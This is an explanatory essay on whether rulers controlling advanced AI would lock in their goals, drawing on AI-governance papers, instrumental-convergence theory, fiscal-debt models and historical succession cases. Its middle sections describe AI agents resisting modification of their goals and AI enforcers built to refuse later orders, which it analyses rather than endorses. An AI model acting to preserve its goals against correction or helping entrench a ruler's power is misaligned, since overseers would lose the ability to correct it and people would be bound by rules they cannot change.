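# Why rulers controlling advanced AI would choose to lock in their present goals

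## What it means for a ruler to fix goals

Goal lock-in is a topic in AI governance and the study of the long-term future. It concerns the possibility that whoever controls the most powerful AI systems could use them to keep a chosen set of goals in force for a very long time, perhaps as long as civilisation lasts. A "ruler" here is the person or small group that instructs the most powerful AI systems in a state or in the world, such as a president, a party committee or the management of a company.

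Rulers tried to make their goals permanent long before computers. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of gods other than Aten, tried to erase the other gods' names, and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the traditional religion gradually returned and many of the monuments were taken down. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use him as an example of a leader who seems to have wanted lasting influence but lacked the means to get it. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would provide the means.

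### Feasibility and willingness

"AGI and Lock-in" argues in three steps, all of which assume that AGI exists. First, people could store a detailed description of a goal without losing any of it. Second, with enough investment, they could build institutions out of AI systems that pursue the goal faithfully until something outside stops them or the goal itself implies that they should stop. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. The paper's most confident claim is about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by stagnating completely. It also rates a trillion years of stability as more likely than not to be possible, barring an encounter with aliens.

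These are all estimates of what people could do. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they argue mainly for feasibility and discuss only briefly whether anyone would want such an institution. They also allow that perhaps "almost no humans" would build an ultra-stable institution around a goal they could not change later. So even if the technology could work as they describe, rulers might decline to use it in its strictest form.

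For someone designing safeguards, a ruler's ability to fix goals may be reason enough to worry. In a 2017 email quoted in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warned Elon Musk against setting up any arrangement in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to", an objection that holds whatever Musk would have chosen. A forecast also has to estimate whether a ruler would choose to fix goals. Leaving aside goals that become fixed without anyone deciding to fix them, the probability that a ruler fixes goals is the probability that some ruler is able to, multiplied by the probability that a ruler who is able to does so. The feasibility argument helps estimate the first probability but is little help with the second.

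### Definitions of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, because only a few possibilities still have a real chance. They mean the uncertainty of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but cannot predict things like the weather. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event under this definition.

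Global value lock-in worries them most. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt values outside it. They apply the term to cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is. A ruler who fixes goals in one country causes global value lock-in only if that country goes on to dominate the world or keeps a lasting share of global power.

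Other writers define the term differently. The philosopher Toby Ord earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because whether a change is possible depends on who is able to make it, and that is hard to settle when some of the actors are AI systems that people have designed to dislike certain changes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which need not involve a ruler or a goal.

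Under the broader definition, a goal can be locked in even if the ruler keeps the power to drop it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers people in power who shape society in a certain way and keep it that way indefinitely. They could change their minds and alter it, but "it's just that they won't". MacAskill regards this as one of the central cases of lock-in, and a definition based on ability would exclude it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the broader definition, which is that it puts a rash decree in the same class as the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

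If a ruler remains free to change a goal, locking it in for a very long time requires the ruler's views to settle almost completely. Suppose a ruler who never dies has a one in a thousand chance each year of abandoning a goal. The goal then has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.999^1000) and practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of abandoning it would have to average about seven in ten million.

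### How AI would hold a goal in place

A ruler could fix goals through an AI-enforced institution, in which AI systems interpret and enforce the rules while keeping to a stored set of goals. MacAskill's Forethought essay outlines how a dominant power could set one up around a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then store copies in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. That AGI might run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police system would obey the constitution, block attempts to build forces that did not, and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The working systems would have to keep learning, which might cause value drift, a change in goals that their earlier versions did not choose and would not have approved. To catch this, the institution would reload the original AGI, which has learned nothing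 since, and have it examine the others. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. For difficult cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many original copies, briefing each one differently and comparing their judgments. If some argument kept unsettling the copies, a cautious institution could keep its systems away from that argument, or even halt philosophy altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about preventing drift than about storing the goals, since they cannot rule out every source of drift. The scheme also requires a way to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend, which researchers do not yet have.

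This machinery does not determine who may amend the stored goal, so the ruler has to decide that separately. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution's values can depend on certain people's decisions while remaining stable against everything else. A ruler could even store only an instruction to obey the ruler's latest orders. The same enforcers and checks would then protect a ruler with no fixed goals, so if AI makes permanent goals feasible, it also lets a ruler permanently keep the power to change them.

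The constitution that the AI company Anthropic has written for its model Claude resembles a stored specification today, but is much weaker. It guides the model, and Anthropic can revise it and has done so. Reason (2026) discussed a new version in January 2026 in connection with the concentration of power.

### Four levels of binding

"Making a regime permanent" can refer to several different arrangements, and they leave different people free to change the goal.

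| Level | What the ruler arranges | Who can still change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in office | Nobody can remove the ruler | The ruler, at any time |
| Keeping the regime after the ruler's death | The same party, family or army goes on governing | Each successor |
| Binding others | No subject, official or successor can change the goal | The ruler alone |
| Self-binding | The ruler gives up the power to change the goal as well | Nobody |

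Take a ruler who believes in one religion and wants it to remain the official religion of the state.

Entrenching power makes a ruler hard to remove, whatever the ruler's goals are or become. Suppose a ruler has made a religion official and stays in office by having AI systems run the police and the army and report every plot. The religion remains official only as long as the ruler wants it to. The ruler might later convert or lose interest, and the law would change accordingly. MacAskill similarly allows that a dictator of the whole world might later cede power or reflect extensively on what to value, so many futures would in principle remain open.

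The ruler may also want the regime to survive. A trusted heir can take over the same security services and official creed, but he is then free to change or ignore the creed. Iran's regime recently outlived its ruler. US and Israeli airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him about a week later. In July, Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported that the son's whereabouts were a mystery and that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. By November, six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026). Charter 97's *Кто сейчас управляет Ираном?* (2026), a Russian summary of The Economist's account, adds that the leader's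 absence had weakened the clergy's influence on daily life and that women without headscarves were increasingly common in Tehran. The Islamic Republic's institutions had survived while some of the rules they existed to enforce had loosened, though less than nine months after a violent succession it is too soon to judge where the country is heading.

To bind others, a ruler needs a constraint that holds even against an heir with all the powers of the office. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she had no hold over the next queen, Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Mass a few years later. Some states try to bind later rulers with a written constitution. The amendment clause of Iran's constitution (Iran Chamber Society, *Article 177*) requires the Leader's signature and a referendum for any revision, and it makes some contents "unalterable",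 including Islam as the official religion and its Twelver Ja'fari school. The clause works only if later officials are willing to uphold it. AI enforcers would not depend on that willingness. They would refuse an heir's order to disestablish the religion, though they would accept the same order from the ruler who set them up. With such enforcers, an earlier pharaoh could have stopped Akhenaten from abandoning Egypt's old gods.

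Even then the ruler would have to decide what exactly to fix. Religions split, and their authorities revise doctrine. The ruler could have enforcers follow whatever the clergy currently teach, but then the clergy would decide what the goal is. Enforcers that instead hold to the creed as it stood on a certain date may one day protect a faith that few believers recognise. Finnveden and colleagues raise this as a general problem with old goals in a changed world, and say that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new facts depends on the goal.

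If a ruler bound himself, the enforcers would refuse even his own orders to change the goals. Read literally, the Iranian clause makes no exception for the sitting Leader. But a constitution that relies on people can leave the matter vague, since a Leader who wanted a different religion would find out at the time whether officials would go along. AI enforcers would need to be told in advance whether to obey him. A ruler who told them to ignore any later change of mind could lose his faith at sixty and spend the rest of his life under a religious law he no longer believed in and could not repeal. A ruler would never come to regret the law if he took another route, which MacAskill describes, in which a zealot uses future technology to alter his own mind so that no evidence could ever shake his certainty that his religion is true.

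Self-binding can also be much narrower, fixing one response and leaving the rest of the ruler's goals open. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that advanced AI could let a country commit irrevocably, without anyone else's agreement, to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliation also hurt that country.

The four levels do not lead naturally from one to the next. A ruler could fix a constitution and then resign, binding everybody without staying in office. Self-binding also takes away some of the power that staying in office provides, because enforcers that refuse the ruler's orders limit what the ruler can do. For a mortal ruler, the difference between binding others and self-binding lasts only a lifetime, because once a ruler who has bound everyone else dies, nobody is left who can change the goal.

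### Matching motives to levels

A ruler can have a reason to keep power without having a reason to fix goals, so anyone who proposes a motive for lock-in has to say which of the two it supports. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, for example, that AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that human decision-makers might have to make society far more stable simply to survive and keep their influence through their natural lives. This gives a ruler a strong reason to stay in office but no reason to care which religion is official in a thousand years, and someone preparing for rapid and unpredictable change may well want as much freedom to act as possible. Other motives in the paper do concern goals, such as the temptation to protect any preference one has about the future, but that claim needs its own argument.

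The historical record is good evidence that rulers want to stay in office and control what others believe, but almost no evidence either way about whether they would give up the power to change their own policies. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to control the long-term future once they can, because attempts "to hold on to power or to entrench specific ideologies" have been so common. The examples in the Forethought essay include Hitler's Night of the Long Knives, which secured his office by crushing opposition inside his own party. Another is the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III tried to control other people's beliefs by eradicating the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, about 200,000 of whom died. No ruler in the examples gives up the power to change his own policy. This does not show that rulers would refuse to do so,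 since none of them had enforcers who could be relied on to disobey him if he later tried to change it.

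## Whether having a goal is a reason to preserve it

Since history cannot show whether rulers would bind themselves if they could, the most general argument that they would comes from theory. It applies to anyone who has a goal, whatever the goal is, and it has four premises:

1. A ruler deciding what to do now compares possible futures by the goals he has now.
2. Whoever holds power later will act on the goals they have then. This could be an heir, an institution or the ruler himself in old age.
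3. If those later goals differ from the ruler's present ones, the results will probably serve his present goals less well.
4. The ruler can do something now that makes such a difference less likely.

The ruler therefore has a reason to lock in his present goals. Because the second premise treats his later self as one more person who might hold power, the argument gives him a reason to bind himself as well as others. This conclusion is modest, since he could still have better reasons not to.

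### Origins in the theory of AI agents

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification unless their designers specifically counteracted the tendency. He was thinking of systems that can rewrite their own software. If such a system slightly altered its goals, the change would do harm, judged by its earlier goals, for the rest of its existence, just as a change that made it faster would benefit it for that long. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. He expects a system to guard against this by working out exactly what its goals are and then storing them as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

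The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same tendency "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He made it part of his instrumental convergence thesis, which he restated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a few things, such as survival, resources and keeping one's goals, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He applies the argument about preserving goals only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. A ruler, for example, may want an official religion for its own sake or because he thinks it keeps the peace. In the second case, the argument gives him no reason to protect the religion if something else turns out to keep the peace better.

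Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. An agent might change its goals to make a promise or threat believable, because storing a goal that will almost never matter takes too many resources, or because it wants to change its own character, for example by becoming compassionate. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a defeated system would rather accept a change that preserves some of its original goals than be destroyed. A ruler who is losing a war might likewise agree to a constitution that keeps his religion and drops the rest of his laws. A ruler with no rivals has nobody to convince with promises or threats and nobody to bargain with, which leaves mainly the exception about character.

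### The version about rulers

MacAskill's Forethought essay applies the argument to people in power. Whatever they value, he writes, keeping power helps them protect or promote it, and once they have secured power for a short time, they may see no reason not to secure it for a little longer. Declining to lock in one's values "might seem morally reckless", because a fascist regime could later take over. A fascist ruler could have the same worry about communism or liberal democracy.

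This turns the argument into one about duty. A ruler who would be embarrassed to stay in office for its own sake may still feel that he has no right to risk the laws his people's descendants will live under. Because fascists and liberals can both use the argument, it cannot show which values deserve to last, but very different rulers may find it persuasive.

MacAskill's examples, in which societies fall to a rival ideology, support staying in power and binding others. An example supporting self-binding would need a ruler who expects to become a fascist himself. The four premises cover that case too, but the charge of recklessness is weaker there, because someone who imagines changing his mind can usually also imagine having had a good reason to. A ruler who thinks he might be wrong also faces the problem that locking in a mistake would be reckless too.

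### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument's claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. An argument meant to apply to any goal can appeal only to means-rationality, which requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. A ruler who loses his faith and then lets the religious law lapse does not violate this requirement. The law was in force while he had the goal of maintaining it, and by the time it lapsed he no longer had that goal.

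An obvious objection is that an agent that gives up a goal could have foreseen failing to achieve it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection, and they answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure happens. In online discussion of their paper, one critic pressed the objection with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she needs to get one. On this view, an agent is irrational when it fails to take a necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure happens.

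Other critics argued that the paper leaves out how an agent with a goal judges the future, and one of them put the point in symbols. Let *V*₀ be the agent's present way of valuing states of the world, *V*ₜ its way of valuing them at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent could try to maximise either of two totals:

- the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ), which scores every later state by the goals the agent has today;
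- the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), which scores each state by whatever goals the agent has at the time.

An agent that maximises the first total will normally resist having its goals changed, while one that maximises the second would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. A ruler of the second kind would not need constitutions, since he could make himself content with any religion or none. Southan replied that the argument does not depend on either formula. He accepted that preserving a goal is usually useful and can be rational, and claimed only that abandoning one is not irrational. He also accepted that a superintelligent system might preserve its goals for other reasons.

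This concession matters more for predicting what rulers will do than the dispute about the word "irrational" does. A ruler who wants his religion to be official in a thousand years wants something about the world, and like Marian he can see that losing the goal would make that outcome less likely. The timing problem is a stronger objection for goals that a person cares about only while he has them. A ruler may enjoy building palaces and plan to build more, but if he expects to find palaces dull at seventy, he has no reason to make himself keep liking them. The argument for preserving goals is therefore strongest for ideological and religious aims and weak for pleasures.

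### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning each possible outcome a random number for how much she would like it. No outcome is more likely than another to please her, and how much she likes one doesn't depend on how much she likes any other. If Sia faces a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

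Some preferences become predictable when one decision leads to another. In Gallow's example, Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*. Before that, she can keep her desires or swap them for new ones that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she ends up with, there is a 50% chance that she already prefers *a*, in which case the swap makes no difference. Otherwise she prefers *b*, and the swap would leave her with *a* instead. So she never gains by changing her desires and sometimes loses.

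Gallow then lets Sia also care about whether her desires change. Keeping them gets her the better of *a* and *b* with her old desires, while changing them gets her *a* with her new desires. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Sia keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

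The same mechanism biases Sia towards choices that leave her more choices later. In another of Gallow's examples, she is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she can trust herself to choose well later, she should take the first prize only if she likes it more than all the others. With ten prizes, and values drawn in the same way, the chance that she likes the first one most is one in ten.

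In both examples, it helps Sia to leave the later decision to someone who shares her present desires and has several options. A ruler may be unable to have both. A religious law that he cannot repeal protects his goal by removing his options, so one of Gallow's biases favours it and another counts against it. A ruler satisfies both biases if he expects his values to stay the same and keeps his freedom to act on them. Gallow warns that a bias towards possible further choices is different from a bias towards survival. Under his assumptions, Sia might well play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave her another decision to make and the safe option ended the game.

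Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias depends on how predictable the results of the act itself are, so it doesn't necessarily favour lock-in. Lock-in by definition makes the future less uncertain, but an attempt to impose a permanent constitution might provoke resistance that nobody could foresee. The bias can also be slight. In Gallow's example, Sia has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each of three acts.

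These results show only that some choices are more likely than others, and a more likely choice can still be unlikely. They also depend on the decision Sia faces. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow describes a case in which her only goal is to press a certain button as often as possible, and pressing it changes her goal. She serves that goal best by letting it change. A ruler's desires are far from random, so the percentages don't apply to rulers, but the reasoning behind them does. A change of goals is a risk because the later self may use its options badly, which is a reason to protect the goals but not to remove the options.

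### From a reason to a decision

The current debate is about whether agents are likely to pursue something just because it would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom starts from the claim that certain means would raise the chance of achieving many goals, and infers that many agents are likely to pursue those means. The inference is doubtful because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad argues that anyone claiming that AI systems would disempower humanity has to show that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree whatever else they valued. He finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical ones show this.

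He is writing about AI systems that seek power, but the argument about rulers has the same gap. An unrepealable law might well make a religion more likely to survive. But the ruler may also want to be loved, to win the next war and to decide things for himself, and the law could get in the way of all of these. How much he would give up depends on how strongly he holds the faith. The general argument leaves that strength unspecified because it is meant to apply to every goal.

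Thorstad adds that very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, and that most would find it unappealing. This is weak evidence about rulers, because people who reach supreme power are not a random sample. But they stand out for wanting power, and binding themselves to their present goals requires giving some of it up.

Humans also know less about what they want than the agents in these models do. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may often be because they do not know exactly what those goals are. They want their beliefs about their goals to change as they learn about themselves. People also sometimes knowingly acquire new goals. For example, someone who does not especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom notes that such a person may already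 have a goal that the change serves, such as becoming someone who cares about another person in that way. The example therefore does not refute the argument, but it does show that people can welcome a change in what they value most.

A ruler could leave his goals vague until he had to tell AI enforcers exactly what to protect. He might then find that he had never decided whether he cared about his religion's doctrine, its clergy, his subjects' moral conduct or his own place in history. A ruling committee would find this even harder, because each member might want to preserve something different. Some rulers would settle for a rough text and lock it in. Others might discover while drafting it that they did not want any version enough to make it permanent.

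### Goals with fixed content and goals that defer

Philosophers disagree about whether merely having a goal gives a person any reason to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* considers a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button would start one. He ought to intend to press it according to theories that base reasons on desires, but presumably not according to theories that base them on what is valuable, even though the intention would be coherent with his other aims. A forecast of what a ruler will do depends less on which theory is true than on how he thinks about his own goals. If he wants his religion to prevail and asks for no further justification, he can go straight from having that goal to protecting it, but if he wants it to prevail because he believes it is true, he has a reason to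 find out whether he is wrong.

The first ruler has a fixed goal, "this faith forever", while the second wants "whatever I would endorse after thinking". Today both might make the same religion official and punish the same rebels. Both have a reason to preserve their goals, but they would have to do it in different ways.

A ruler might base a law against other religions on a verse of scripture, and scholars might then find early manuscripts which suggest that a later scribe added the verse. If the ruler has a fixed-content goal, he loses nothing by keeping the law, and he has some reason to suppress the find because it might lead him or his heirs to waver. If he has a deferring goal, he wants to do what he would endorse after thinking, so he needs the scholars to publish and their opponents to answer them. He also needs advisers who will tell him if the evidence goes against him, and he needs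 to be able to repeal the law if he concludes that it was a mistake. If he had told his enforcers to silence such scholars and refuse any repeal, he would have protected the law but defeated his own goal, because he could no longer learn what he would endorse or act on it.

This follows from Bostrom's own restriction of the argument to final goals. For the deferring ruler, the official religion is a subgoal, his best current answer to the question of what he would endorse, and he should expect to revise it. He has reason to preserve his ability to keep answering that question, rather than his current answer. Other philosophers have made general arguments that support a similar conclusion. Sharadin recounts in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that John Rawls held that people would want some goods if they exercise their capacity to form, revise and pursue goals,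 whatever those goals are. Christine Korsgaard argued that any rational agent, whatever it is pursuing, has an instrumental reason to value its ability to have goals at all.

A ruler with a deferring goal can still be dangerous, because he may defer only to his own later judgment. He would then have strong reason to stay in office and to stop others from changing the law before he has made up his mind. MacAskill includes values that contain a procedure for revising themselves among those that could persist for a very long time, and a ruler might well try to lock in such a procedure. He would have to specify which changes of mind count as the result of thinking. His goal works as intended if he gives up the law because the manuscripts convince him, but not if he does so because a courtier has drugged him or an AI system has been feeding him forged manuscripts. He could therefore have good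 reason to order his enforcers to ignore a repeal that he signs while drugged or deceived, but to obey one that he signs after hearing the scholars out.

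## Fear of successors

A ruler can guard against courtiers who would drug or deceive him, but if he is mortal, he will not live to see what his heirs do with his laws. Suppose that each handover of power has a 0.7 probability of preserving the founder's aims, and that nobody revives them once an heir has dropped them. The probability that they survive ten handovers is then 0.7^10, or about 0.03. If a handover happens every twenty years, ten take only two centuries. At that pace, the aims would need a probability of about 0.986 of surviving each handover to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

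The 0.7 is only an illustration, and the calculation probably underestimates the chance that a founder's aims survive, because it gives every regime the same odds when some choose and train heirs much better than others. If half of regimes keep the founder's aims 95% of the time at each handover and the other half 45% of the time, the average is still 0.7, but the chance of surviving ten handovers rises to about 0.30. Later rulers can also restore abandoned aims, as Egypt's did when they brought back the old gods after Akhenaten. Even so, if a founder does not know which kind of regime he has built, his aims will probably be lost within ten handovers as far as he can tell. If he cares what happens after his death, which not every ruler does, he has a reason to restrict his heirs while he still can.

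### Debt as a constraint on the next government

Economists have studied a mild form of this problem in democracies, where a government may expect to lose office to opponents whose views it knows. It usually cannot forbid them to spend money, but it can limit their spending by leaving them debts.

*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that its successor will want to spend more. Taxes in the model do economic damage, for example by discouraging work, so a government that expected to stay in power would keep them fairly steady over time. The conservative government instead cuts taxes and borrows. Its successor has to repay the debt, which makes further spending more painful to finance, so it spends less than it would have liked. Taxes are therefore too low at first and too high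 later, and a conservative government accepts this waste if it is "stubborn", meaning roughly that it cares more about the level of spending than about the waste. Spending ends up between the levels that the two governments would choose if each held power throughout.

A simplified version shows how loosely debt binds. Suppose the successor would like to spend 100 and inherits a debt *d* that it must repay. It chooses its spending *g* to make this total as small as possible:

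(*g* − 100)² + ¼(*g* + *d*)²

The first term measures how far spending falls short of the target. The second measures the damage from taxes, which have to cover both the spending and the debt. The solution is *g* = 80 − 0.2*d*. Without any debt, the successor spends 80 and taxes are also 80. If the conservative government leaves a debt of 20, its successor cuts spending by only 4, to 76, and raises taxes by 16, to 96.

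In Persson and Svensson's model, a left-wing government that expects a conservative successor has the opposite incentive. It raises taxes and pays off debt so that the conservatives inherit a surplus and find spending more tempting.

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) assumes that governments disagree about what to buy. A government that values defence and expects a successor that values welfare can borrow to buy weapons today, knowing that much of the repayment will come out of the welfare budget. Both sides have this incentive, so debt rises whoever is in office. It rises further the more the two sides disagree and the less likely the present government is to win re-election. A government certain to stay in office has no such reason to borrow, because the repayments would reduce its own future budget.

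The models therefore differ on what a left-wing government does when it expects to lose. Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested them with data from 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994, all of which voted every three years under the same rules and had a legal right to borrow. He couldn't observe how likely a government thought its own defeat was, so he used whether it actually lost, and corrected for the error in that measure with information on how often power changed hands in each municipality. A right-wing government certain of defeat left about 15% more debt than one certain of staying, while a left-wing government certain of defeat left about 11% less. This matches Persson and Svensson's prediction, whereas Alesina and Tabellini's model implies more debt in both cases.

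The correction could mislead if municipalities with frequent changes of power also differ in other ways that affect debt. In a companion study, Pettersson Lidbom compared each municipality with itself over time and found a similar pattern. Under right-wing governments, debt rose by about 12% around elections they lost and 6% around elections they won. Under left-wing governments, it rose by 1.5% around losses and 7.2% around wins. The 1999 draft of *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* also reports that new governments that inherited larger debts cut spending and raised taxes more, so the debt did constrain them to some extent. Four earlier studies, which used American or international data, had found no systematic evidence of strategic borrowing. Pettersson Lidbom attributes this to the small number of US federal elections and to the differences between countries, but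 the evidence for strategic borrowing still comes largely from one country's local politics.

Swedish councillors are in a very different position from a ruler with AI enforcers, but the evidence suggests that politicians try to restrict people who will disagree with them even when the restriction is weak and costly. In the models, a government has this motive only because it might lose office. Its own preferences stay the same, so it never needs to bind itself, and if it is sure to remain in power, it has no reason to bind anyone else. Debt also restricts a successor only while the successor feels obliged to repay it, and in 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsar's debts.

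### The danger of naming an heir

A ruler could choose a successor who shares his aims instead of restricting an unknown one, but this can be dangerous for him. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) explains why. A ruler depends on generals, ministers or nobles who support him in return for rewards. If he grows old without an heir, they have little reason to stay loyal, because nobody can promise that the rewards will continue after his death. They may expect a struggle for power and decide to strike first. Naming an heir reassures them, but it also creates someone who benefits from the ruler's death and can use his position to gather supporters. The political scientist John Herz called this the "crown-prince problem" in 1952.

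The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, partly solves both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the son is young enough to wait for his father to die, whereas a brother of nearly the same age as the ruler may never rule unless he acts soon.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

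| Who succeeds | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| A candidate whom the elite elects | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Part of the difference could reflect the period or the country, so Kokkonen and Sundell also estimated the risk of deposition at each point in a reign for monarchs still on the throne. When they allowed only for trends over time, this risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was 63% lower when they also allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Because twelve states changed their rule of succession during the period, they could also compare states only with themselves. In that comparison, the risk was 66% lower under primogeniture,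 or 79% lower with another historian's narrower definition of deposition.

These comparisons cannot rule out that kings introduced primogeniture when they were already strong, in which case some of the safety came first. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. That fits Tullock's argument, but it is harder to interpret because a coup can also determine which relative comes next, since people who overthrow a king seldom hand the crown to his son. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this risk.

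Primogeniture protects a ruler by taking away his choice of heir, which is a problem if he wants his goals to survive him. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, regard this lack of discretion as an advantage, because elites can predict the next ruler and gather round him. But the eldest son may reject his father's goals. Alexei, the eldest son of Peter the Great of Russia, opposed his father's reforms and died in prison in 1718 after a court condemned him to death. Four years later Peter decreed that the tsar could name any successor he liked, but he died in 1725 without naming one.

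When modern autocrats have to choose between a safer reign and a better chance that their policies will outlast them, they usually seem to choose the safer reign. Jørgen Møller, who wrote a book on succession with Kokkonen and Sundell, says on OUPblog that most of them avoid grooming a successor for fear of a coup, and that many dictatorships therefore do not outlive their first leader. These rulers may still care about their goals, since they cannot pursue them if they lose power early.

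### Three rulers who tried to bind their heirs

Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368 and ruled as the Hongwu emperor, wrote rules for his descendants and told them not to change a word. He issued the first version in 1373 and the final one, the *Ancestral Injunctions*, in 1395. Its thirteen sections covered subjects from sacrifices to palace guards. He had abolished the office of chancellor in 1380 after accusing its holder of treason, and the *Injunctions* prescribed death for any official who proposed restoring it. They also listed countries that his heirs were not to attack.

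His grandson succeeded him in 1398 as the Jianwen emperor and began to remove the imperial uncles, who commanded armies in the provinces. One of them, Zhu Di, rebelled, citing a passage in the *Injunctions* that allowed princes to march against wicked ministers at court. After he overthrew his nephew in July 1402, the new regime restored the Hongwu era retroactively, and 1402 became its thirty-fifth year, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Hongwu Emperor*. Zhu Di thus claimed to be restoring his father's order. Within a few years he had invaded Vietnam, one of the countries on the list. He also appointed secretaries whose successors gradually took over much of a chancellor's work. No Ming emperor ever revived the title of chancellor, so his descendants followed the wording of that instruction for more than two centuries, though much of its purpose was lost.

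Mao Zedong feared a successor like Nikita Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin in a speech to the Soviet Communist Party in February 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Mao came to believe that Khrushchev had also abandoned the revolution, and that someone would do the same in China. A party circular of May 1966, which Mao helped to edit, warned that the party was training people like Khrushchev as successors. Liu Shaoqi, until then the presumed heir, was purged in the Cultural Revolution that followed and died in detention in 1969. That year the party named the defence minister, Lin Biao, as the new heir in its constitution. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. The government accused him of plotting to kill Mao, although historians disagree about how far he was involved.

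Mao finally settled on Hua Guofeng, a less prominent official, and died in September 1976. Within a month Hua had arrested Mao's widow and her closest allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice purged, was the most powerful man in China. The party went on to abandon Mao's economic programme, allowing family farming, private business and foreign investment, and in 1981 it formally condemned the Cultural Revolution. But it preserved much of Mao's reputation. Deng told the journalist Oriana Fallaci in 1980 that the party would not treat Mao as Khrushchev had treated Stalin, and Mao's portrait still hangs over Tiananmen Square.

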